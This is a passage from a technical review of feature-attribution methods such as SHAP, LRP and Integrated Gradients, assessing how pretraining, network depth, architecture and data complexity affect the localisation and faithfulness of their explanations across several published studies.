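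Cedro and Chlebus describe the scores on collapsed lungs as near zero and suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the marked areas. The scores are low, but the masks are tiny, and DenseNet-169 scored more than twice the chance level. Agreement with a human mask also doesn't measure faithfulness, so a low score could mean either that the map is wrong or that the network uses something outside the mask, such as a chest drain.

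Feature permutation gives some indirect evidence because it measures how the model responds to changes in the image. On COVID-19, feature permutation scored 0.377 for DenseNet-169 and GradientSHAP scored 0.223, so the network seems to depend on the infected areas more than its GradientSHAP maps suggest. On collapsed lungs, feature permutation was close to chance for every network, though its patches are coarse for such small masks.

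### The effect of pretraining

Pretraining improved localisation in some comparisons and worsened it in others. Of 60 tests, 30 found a significant difference, split evenly between the two directions. The GradientSHAP scores were as follows:

| Network and pretraining data | Pets: scratch | Pretrained | COVID-19: scratch | Pretrained | Collapsed lung: scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
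| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.336 | 0.356 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | 0.354 | 0.329 | 0.209 | 0.225 | 0.030 | 0.019 |

The pretrained DenseNet failed to converge on pets and COVID-19, so only its result on collapsed lungs is useful. Surprisingly, pretraining it on more than 200,000 chest X-rays left its AUC unchanged at 0.86 but brought its localisation close to chance. For ResNet-50, ImageNet pretraining raised the AUC on collapsed lungs from 0.77 to 0.87 without improving the GradientSHAP localisation score.

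These comparisons use the same architecture but different training procedures. In the pretrained networks, only the final classification layer was trained at first, then all layers were trained at a much lower learning rate. The differences could come from this schedule as well as from the initial weights.

Cedro and Chlebus also replaced the weights of ten randomly chosen layers with random values and measured how much the attribution maps changed. They defined the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. For GradientSHAP on pets, the change was 0.77 for ResNet-18 and 0.89 for ResNet-101. It was 0.80 for ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 0.996 for the pretrained version.

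The researchers conclude that maps from deeper and pretrained networks depend more on learned weights. But, as in other randomisation tests, noisier maps would produce the same result. Randomising ten layers also affects more than half of ResNet-18 but only a tenth of ResNet-101, so the test wasn't the same for both networks. The larger change in ResNet-101 is consistent with depth making gradients more erratic, but it isn't strong evidence of it.

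### An earlier test with four ResNets

The 2026 study extends a smaller one, *Beyond the Black Box* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2024). *Beyond the Black Box* trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on the COVID-19 X-rays, using a single random seed. It applied three attribution methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. It measured Relevance Rank Accuracy and the share of positive attribution inside the mask.

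Accuracy fell with depth, from 98.4% for ResNet-18 to 95.9% for ResNet-101, but localisation hardly changed. The four networks did not differ significantly in eleven of twelve tests. The exception was the plain gradient on COVID-19 images, where Relevance Rank Accuracy was 0.199 for ResNet-18 and 0.175 for ResNet-101. GradientSHAP scored between 0.115 and 0.118 on these images for all four networks.

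GradientSHAP scored about 0.25 on healthy images. Chance alone gives healthy images a higher score than patients' images, because the masks for healthy people cover both lungs and those for patients cover only the diseased areas. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the maps were better.

Depth, parameter count and accuracy changed together in this study, though the training settings were the same. Those settings probably caused the fall in accuracy. In the 2026 study, which used a different optimiser and allowed up to 100 epochs instead of 50, ResNet-101 was at least as accurate as ResNet-18 on the same dataset. Without more seeds, the difference in the gradient maps could also come from one unusually good or bad training run.

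The small differences in the GradientSHAP scores suggest that any effect of size on this measure was minor. They are better evidence than the eleven non-significant tests, which don't prove that size has no effect.

### LRP on grids of images

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) evaluated LRP with localisation tests that don't need human outlines, using seven pretrained ImageNet classifiers: VGG11, VGG19, ResNet-18, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet.

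In the Grid Pointing Game, four images of different classes form a 2 × 2 grid, and the attribution method explains the network's score for one class. The result is the share of positive attribution that falls on the image of that class, so a map that spreads attribution evenly gets 0.25. The grids contained only images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The test can still penalise a correct map, for example if a picture of one breed of dog raises the network's score for another breed.

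The second test, DiFull, removes this ambiguity. The network processes each of the four images separately, and each class score is connected to only one of them. Any attribution to the other three must be wrong, because they can't affect the score. This tests one aspect of faithfulness directly, but it can't show whether attribution within the connected image is correct.

Rao and colleagues used LRP-ε in the dense layers, a separate rule for pixel values in the first convolutional layer, and LRP-γ in the other convolutional layers. They tested γ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, and in the limit where LRP-γ becomes LRP-z+. On the Grid Pointing Game, attributions with γ up to 0.01 localised poorly, especially at the input. Attributions with higher values, including the limit, localised well on VGG19 and ResNet-152. The version with LRP-z+ outperformed every other method in the study.

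That success depends partly on the score, which ignores negative attribution and so favors rules that suppress it. Rao and colleagues also point out that such rules mostly preserve the signs of the relevance at the last convolutional layer. Relevance that is on the right image at that layer stays on it as LRP propagates it back to the input. This explains how LRP can pick out the right image even though its positive-only layers blend the classes.

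### Explaining fewer layers of the same network

Rao and colleagues also varied depth without retraining. They treated the lower layers as fixed preprocessing and explained only the layers above, using the lower layers' output as the features. The network's weights and accuracy stay the same, and only the number of layers the explanation passes through changes.

Gradient × input localised poorly at the input, where positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the correct image as inside it. Both Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients improved steadily as the explanation covered fewer layers, and at the last convolutional layer they did about as well as Grad-CAM. The pattern was the same for all seven networks. LRP with the z+ rule localised well at every layer.

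This is better evidence about depth than a comparison of ResNet-18 with ResNet-101, although it concerns the depth of the explanation rather than the size of the network. Resolution also changes, because higher layers have fewer positions and the researchers enlarged the maps from those layers to the size of the image. Neurons in higher layers also respond to more class-specific features.

The researchers blurred the finished maps to reduce noise at the input. On VGG19, a wide enough blur made Integrated Gradients at the input localise better than Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. The unblurred Integrated Gradients map was therefore noisy but had roughly the right total attribution in each area. The same could be true of the GradientSHAP maps in the scaling studies. Relevance Rank Accuracy ranks individual pixels, so scattered noise lowers it even when the right region has the most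 attribution overall.

Blurring improved gradient × input attributions on VGG19, which has no batch normalisation, but not on the ResNets. To find out whether normalisation was responsible, Rao and colleagues tested a version of VGG19 that has it, and blurring did not systematically improve the attributions. They suggest that normalisation centres the inputs to the next layer around zero, which makes the signs of the contributions nearly random and leaves more of the information in the biases. Gradient × input does not include the biases, so blurring cannot recover that information. The comparison between the two VGG19 networks is unusually informative because they have the same convolutional and dense layers, although they were trained separately.

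The seven networks differ in architecture, depth, parameter count and accuracy, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. The methods ranked consistently across the networks, which shows that the findings aren't specific to one of them. The study included no transformers.

### Changing the wiring but not the function

LRP-z+ does well on DiFull when the network has its usual structure, but Rao and colleagues showed that a small change to the network can make it do poorly. They added two neurons that both sum the activations from the three disconnected images, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two cancel in the next layer, so the output stays the same.

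Suppose the connected image contributes 1 to the output and the activations from the other three add up to 99. The new neurons contribute 99 and −99. LRP-z+ leaves out the −99 and divides the relevance 1 to 99, so 99% of it goes to images that can't affect the output. Gradient × input attributions wouldn't change.

The design is unrealistic, but it separates the effect of wiring from that of every other kind of complexity. The function, its accuracy and the data stay the same, but the map goes from almost entirely right to almost entirely wrong. A difference between two architectures' LRP-z+ maps therefore does not prove that the networks use different parts of the image.

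### A climate comparison

*Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of network on the task of identifying the decade of a global map of annual temperatures. The maps came from 40 climate simulations covering 1920 to 2080, and each map had 13,680 grid points.

One network was a multilayer perceptron, which treats the map as a list of numbers. The other was a convolutional network with one convolutional layer, which keeps the positions of the grid points. Bommer and colleagues measured each attribution method's robustness, faithfulness, complexity, localisation and response to randomisation, all relative to a random map.

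Some results held for both networks. LRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did well on robustness, faithfulness and complexity but worse on randomisation. The plain gradient and its averaged versions were about as robust and did better on randomisation, but were less faithful and scored worse on complexity. However, the methods' robustness, complexity and localisation scores differed between the two architectures. A method that gives compact maps for one network may therefore not do so for another, even when both learn the same task from the same data.

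This comparison changes the type of network, so it can't isolate the effect of depth or parameter count. The localisation and faithfulness scores didn't change in the same way between architectures, which shows why localisation is a poor substitute for faithfulness when comparing networks.

### Language models

These results may not hold for language models, which process words instead of pixels and rely on attention layers. The AttnLRP tests on language models compared attribution methods, so they don't show how any one method's maps change as models grow.

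A useful test would compare language models of several sizes trained on the same text, measuring how much each model's output changes when the words ranked highest by SHAP or LRP are removed. It should also include the larger models at an earlier point in training, when they were only as accurate as a smaller one. Otherwise, differences in the attributions could be due to accuracy rather than size.

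## Experiments that vary the data

With artificial data, researchers know how each feature affects the target and can make the task harder one step at a time. But each new dataset needs a newly trained network, which may fit less well.

### Nonlinear effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated tables of data in which the target is a sum of separate effects plus noise:

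$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{12} \beta_j\, g(X_j) + \varepsilon .$$

The function $g$ was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. Of the 12 features, four had weak effects ($\beta_j = 0.1$), four medium (0.4) and four strong (1). Koenen and Wright repeated the simulation with 200 networks and 2,000 samples. For each feature, they calculated the correlation between its true effects, $\beta_j\, g(x_j)$, and its attributions over 1,000 test cases. A correlation of 1 means that the attributions rise and fall exactly with the true effects, even if the two differ in scale or average.

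The paper shows the correlations in charts and describes the pattern in words. LRP-αβ correlated moderately with the true effects when the effects were linear, but became unreliable as they grew more complex. LRP-0, computed as gradient × input, correlated strongly with linear and partly linear effects but only moderately with the other nonlinear ones, even when the effects were strong. SHAP and its faster variants for neural networks, such as DeepSHAP, had high correlations throughout.

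The networks explained 81% of the target's variance when the effects were linear and 60% with either kind of nonlinear effect. This poorer fit can't be the main reason for LRP's decline, because SHAP still did well on the same networks.

LRP-0 can go wrong when a network's output jumps. Suppose a feature is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, and the output is 0 below 0.5, rises linearly to 1 between 0.5 and 0.6, and stays at 1 after that. On the rise, LRP-0 multiplies the slope of 10 by the feature's value, which gives an attribution between 5 and 6. Everywhere else the slope is zero, so the attribution is too. These attributions have a correlation of only about 0.05 with the feature's true effect. SHAP's attribution is the output minus its average, which has a correlation of 1 with the true effect.

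LRP-αβ has a different problem, which can occur even with linear effects. A feature's attribution can change when its contribution doesn't, because it depends on how much other features cancel that contribution. For example, suppose a neuron adds $x_1$ and $x_2$, with α = 2 and β = 1. At (1, −0.5) the total is 0.5, and LRP-αβ gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1. At (1, −0.9) the total is 0.1, and $x_1$ gets only 0.2, although it adds 1 to the total in both cases.

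The simulation is also unusually easy for SHAP. Interventional SHAP separates the effects in an additive model exactly, so its correlation would be 1 for any $g$ if the network had learned the function perfectly. The features were also independent and didn't interact, so the simulation leaves out the cases where Shapley values are hardest to estimate or interpret. Koenen and Wright leave interactions to future work.

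### Scaling and encoding

In another simulation, Koenen and Wright gave all 12 features equal effects and varied how they prepared the data without changing the information in it. They left continuous features unscaled, divided each by its largest absolute value, or converted each to z-scores by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

With z-scores, most methods agreed closely on simple effects. With the other two options, LRP-0 became less accurate and less stable as the effects became more complex. LRP-0 has an implicit baseline of zero, which is the feature's average only after z-scoring. It also multiplies any error in the slope by the feature's value. If the slope is off by 0.1, the attribution is off by 0.01 at a value of 0.1 but by 1 at a value of 10. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT avoided much of this decline when they used the average as their baseline,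 which LRP-0 can't do.

Categorical features must be encoded as numbers before a network can use them. Label encoding numbers the categories in an arbitrary order. One-hot encoding gives every category its own column of zeros and ones, and dummy encoding does the same but leaves out one category. Binary encoding represents the category's number in binary, with one column per digit. Koenen and Wright summed the attributions of each feature's columns to get one value per feature.

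One-hot encoding gave the most accurate attributions. Label encoding hurt the methods with a zero baseline, and LRP-αβ did little better than guessing with dummy encoding. The encoding also affected how well the networks fitted the data, as the share of variance explained ($R^2$) shows:

| Categories per feature | Label | One-hot | Dummy | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
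| 12 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Part of one-hot encoding's advantage may therefore come from better networks, especially with 12 categories. Comparisons between methods on the same encoding don't have this problem.

### Telling relevant features from irrelevant ones

A method can follow each feature's effect accurately and still rank the features badly. Koenen and Wright tested this with 20 features, only ten of which affected the target. For each prediction, they counted how many of those ten were among the ten features with the largest absolute attributions.

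The plain gradient, which had failed to follow individual effects, separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when the effects were linear. LRP-0 did worse in general and had serious trouble with nonlinear effects, partly because it multiplies the slope by the feature's value. A strong feature with a slope of 5 gets an attribution of only 0.05 at a value of 0.01, while an irrelevant feature with a slope of 0.1 left over from imperfect training gets 0.2 at a value of 2.

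An attribution near zero in one prediction may therefore only mean that the feature is close to the baseline.

DeepSHAP was the most reliable method overall. It did better than the general-purpose SHAP estimator, possibly because that estimator used only 50 samples and was therefore noisy. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which used the average as their single baseline, did much worse than DeepSHAP at this task, although all three had followed the individual effects about equally well.

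### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, created a similar test for images. Each dataset has 40,000 grey images of 64 × 64 pixels that contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks, and a network has to tell two classes apart. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, the image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
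- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it.
- In the moving task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appear, and each is either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two signs match.

The background is independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, or a photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels, so pixels just outside a shape become suppressor variables that help a network cancel the noise inside the shape.

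The researchers trained a linear model, a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network, and compared 16 attribution methods, including KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, Shapley value sampling and LRP. All the SHAP methods used a baseline of zero. The researchers ran LRP with its library's default settings, so the results don't cover other LRP rules. The scores included the share of absolute attribution that fell on the shapes and how far the attribution would have to move to match them.

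Smoothed noise usually led to worse attribution maps than independent noise. DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Shapley value sampling gave very similar results, and no method was best in every task. With smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which detects edges without using the network, beat nearly all the attribution methods on the moving and XOR tasks.

The filter's success is weaker evidence against the attribution methods than it seems. The researchers smoothed the background much more strongly than the shapes, so the outlines of the shapes were almost the only edges in the image. An edge detector would do well on such images whatever the network had learned.

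Nonlinear tasks gave more variable scores than the linear one, but other things changed between tasks as well. To make every task learnable, the researchers adjusted the weight of the shapes relative to the background until average accuracy reached at least 80%:

| Task | Independent noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
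| Moving | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| XOR | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In the moving task, the shapes had about 19 times the weight they had in the linear task, so they were much easier to see. They were also smaller. Before blurring, a moving shape covered 64 pixels, or 1.6% of the image, while the two marked areas in the linear task covered 12.5%. A map that spread attribution evenly over the image would therefore put eight times as much of it in the right place in the linear task. For these reasons, the scores can't show how much of the difference between tasks comes from nonlinearity.

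The comparison of backgrounds has the same weakness in three of the four tasks, because the weight of the shapes changed along with the noise. Smoothing had its clearest effect in the moving task, but the weight also fell there, from 0.575 to 0.375. Only XOR had the same weight with both kinds of noise, and its accuracies were at least 99.9%. The later experiment by Gjølbye and colleagues kept the signal strength fixed, so it is better evidence that correlated backgrounds make maps match the shapes less well.

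The convolutional network produced better maps when the shapes moved, while the multilayer perceptron's maps were relatively better when the shapes stayed in place. On the moving task with independent noise, both networks passed the researchers' accuracy threshold (88.9% for the perceptron and 100% for the convolutional network), but their maps differed greatly. The gap in accuracy may explain some of that difference.

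An earlier version of the benchmark used images of 8 × 8 pixels. LIME's maps were better on these than on the 64 × 64 images, where they were mostly meaningless. The increase from 64 to 4,096 pixels probably made LIME's local linear model much harder to estimate, although the training data and the weight of the shapes also changed.

### Concentrated and distributed signals

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rare signal is easy to explain, given that a correct map has to highlight only one feature. The experiment used graphs, which consist of nodes joined by links, such as proteins and their interactions in biology. A graph neural network repeatedly combines each node's value with those of its neighbours, then averages over all the nodes to make a prediction.

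The artificial graphs had 8 to 12 nodes, and the class depended on one of four kinds of signal. The signal was a single node in the "needle" data, a central node and its neighbours in the "hub" data, a connected group of five nodes in the "pathway" data, and a chain of five nodes with increasing strength in the "cascade" data. The table shows how often the node with the highest attribution was part of the signal.

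| Signal | Network accuracy | LRP-ε | LRP-γ | LRP-αβ | LRP-z+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 64% |
| Pathway | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Cascade | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 60% |
| Needle | 0.80 | 27% | 33% | 33% | 27% |

A randomly chosen node would be right 42% of the time in the pathway and cascade data, where five of 12 nodes carry the signal, but only 12.5% of the time in the needle data. All four rules therefore did slightly better than chance on the needle data. LRP-ε put 16% of its absolute attribution on the correct node, compared with the 12.5% that node would get if attribution were spread evenly.

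The network's accuracy also fell to 0.80 on the needle data, so the maps may be poor because the network performed poorly. All nodes in a graph neural network share the same weights, and the network can distinguish them only by their values and their positions in the graph. If the eight nodes formed a ring, every position would be equivalent, and the network would have to treat them all the same way. An LRP map that spreads attribution over the ring would then describe the network correctly.

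A separate experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Higgins and colleagues report perfect accuracy on all four kinds of data in that experiment, and LRP-ε ranked the needle first in 70% of graphs and gave it 65% of the absolute attribution. LRP-ε can therefore find a concentrated signal. However, it was right in only 80% of the pathway graphs, so its perfect score in the table doesn't hold for every accurate network.

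The plain gradient ranked the needle first in every graph of the separate experiment but gave it only 27% of the absolute attribution. The other 73% went to other nodes, which made its map too detailed. Which method looks better depends on whether the reader wants to find the most important node or wants a map with little attribution on the other nodes.

LRP-z+ probably did poorly because this version of the rule replaces negative inputs with zero. In half of the classes the signal nodes had negative values, so they could receive almost no attribution. This mismatch between the rule and the data would occur however simple the signal was.

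The results were also less clear on real data. Higgins and colleagues trained a network to recognise breast cancer from gene activity and checked whether attribution was concentrated around four known cancer genes. The gene *MYC* and its direct neighbours had an average LRP attribution 2.5 times that of other genes. But a randomly chosen gene from this group outranked a randomly chosen gene outside it only 37% of the time, so a few genes in the group must have had very large attributions while most had small ones. The correct attributions aren't known, so the comparison can't show whether this sparsity is an error.

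### Agreement on 41 datasets

*Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?* (Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared six explanation tools (SHAP, CIU, Dalex, Eli5, Lofo and Skater) on 41 real datasets with two classes each. The researchers trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model on every dataset, 82 models in total, and used each tool to rank the features by their importance to each model. The study didn't include LRP or neural networks.

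The researchers grouped the datasets by 15 properties, such as the number of features and the balance between classes. They left out one group of three datasets and called the larger of the other two groups complex and the smaller one simple. In the complex group, the tools' rankings mostly correlated weakly or negligibly with each other. In the simple group, many correlations were high, but they varied widely and some were negative.

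The paper contradicts itself about which datasets are complex. It describes the complex group as having more features, more rows and more numerical data than average. But its list of complex datasets includes Haberman, with three features, and banknote authentication, with four, while Sonar, with 60, and Spambase, with 57, are on the simple list. The complex list also includes the three Monk's problems and tic-tac-toe, which have only categorical features, as the paper says the simple datasets do.

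Either the descriptions of the two groups or the lists of their datasets appear to be swapped. The lists contain 21 complex and 17 simple datasets, which matches the reported group sizes and suggests that the lists are right. If so, the tools agreed less on a group that includes many datasets with few features, the opposite of what the description implies.

The spread of the correlations points the other way. Ribeiro and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ features without ties is

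$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s positions in the two rankings. With only three features, there are six possible orders, and the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Suppose SHAP gives the three features average importances of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.05. A tiny change that swaps the first two lowers the correlation with the original ranking from 1 to 0.5.

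| Number of features | Correlation after swapping two neighbouring features | Standard deviation for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 0.9999 | 0.13 |

Datasets with few features should therefore give widely scattered correlations, and the "simple" group did. This fits the description better than it fits the lists. It's only a clue, though, because the datasets within a group also differ in other ways, and the paper doesn't contain enough information to settle the matter.

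Having few features can't by itself explain a low average correlation, because the correlation between unrelated rankings averages zero for any number of features. Having many features can lower the average even when two tools agree on the important ones. For example, if the tools rank the ten most important of 60 features identically but order the other 50 at random because the model hardly uses them, their expected correlation is only 0.42.

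Ribeiro and colleagues note that the number of features didn't seem to explain the correlations. The study is weak evidence that complex data make SHAP worse, because the tools measure different things. Lofo, for example, measures how performance changes when a feature is removed, so it can assign no importance to a feature that has an exact copy, while SHAP can still give that feature credit. Low agreement also doesn't show which tool is wrong, or whether any of them is.

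### Trend tests

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, directly compared the effects of data and model complexity. They began with deletion tests and tests that copy important pixels into another image. The tests separated good methods from bad ones on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes), deleting random pixels often lowered the output more than deleting the pixels an attribution method ranked highest.

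As in other deletion tests, the altered images were probably too unfamiliar. A detector for unusual images flagged 10% of the original CIFAR-10 test images but 64% of those with deleted pixels. He and colleagues therefore designed three tests that follow a trend instead:

- For the first, they continue training a network on images with a small white square in one corner until the square triggers a chosen class. They save the network at several stages and check whether the attribution on the square grows along with the probability of that class.
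- The second test uses the finished network and reveals the square gradually, from 10% to 100%. The attribution on the square should again follow the probability.
- The third needs no square. The attribution map should change a lot while the network's error is falling quickly and settle down as training finishes.

Each test's score is the correlation between the two trends. The researchers applied the tests to ten methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, three variants of these, DeepLIFT, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP. They didn't test LRP or any other version of SHAP.

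KernelSHAP and LIME became less faithful as the images became more complex and had the lowest scores on Tiny ImageNet. Integrated Gradients' average over the three tests fell from 0.82 on MNIST to 0.62 on CIFAR-10, while occlusion's fell only from 0.75 to 0.71. The plain gradient, by contrast, did better on Tiny ImageNet than on the simpler data.

To vary the model, He and colleagues trained four convolutional networks with 2.3 to 23.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The scores changed less than they had between datasets, and the researchers concluded that data complexity matters more than model complexity.

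That conclusion depends on the ranges tested. The largest network had ten times as many parameters as the smallest, and all four were about 95% accurate. From MNIST to Tiny ImageNet, the number of input values rose from 1,024 to 150,528 and the number of classes from 10 to 200, while accuracy fell from 98% to 65.5%. The data changed far more than the networks did, and the fall in accuracy could account for some of the effect.

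Another weakness of the second trend test is that a method could score well just by highlighting bright areas, because that corner of the image gets brighter as the white square appears. The first test avoids this problem because the image stays the same while the network changes.

KernelSHAP's decline may also come from the estimator rather than the Shapley values it approximates. He and colleagues suggest that its errors grow because complex data are harder to sample and to fit with a simple model. They used the settings recommended in each method's original paper. On CIFAR-10, LIME's scores improved as they increased the number of samples to about 500. Repeating the KernelSHAP tests with more samples on each dataset would show how much of the decline remains.
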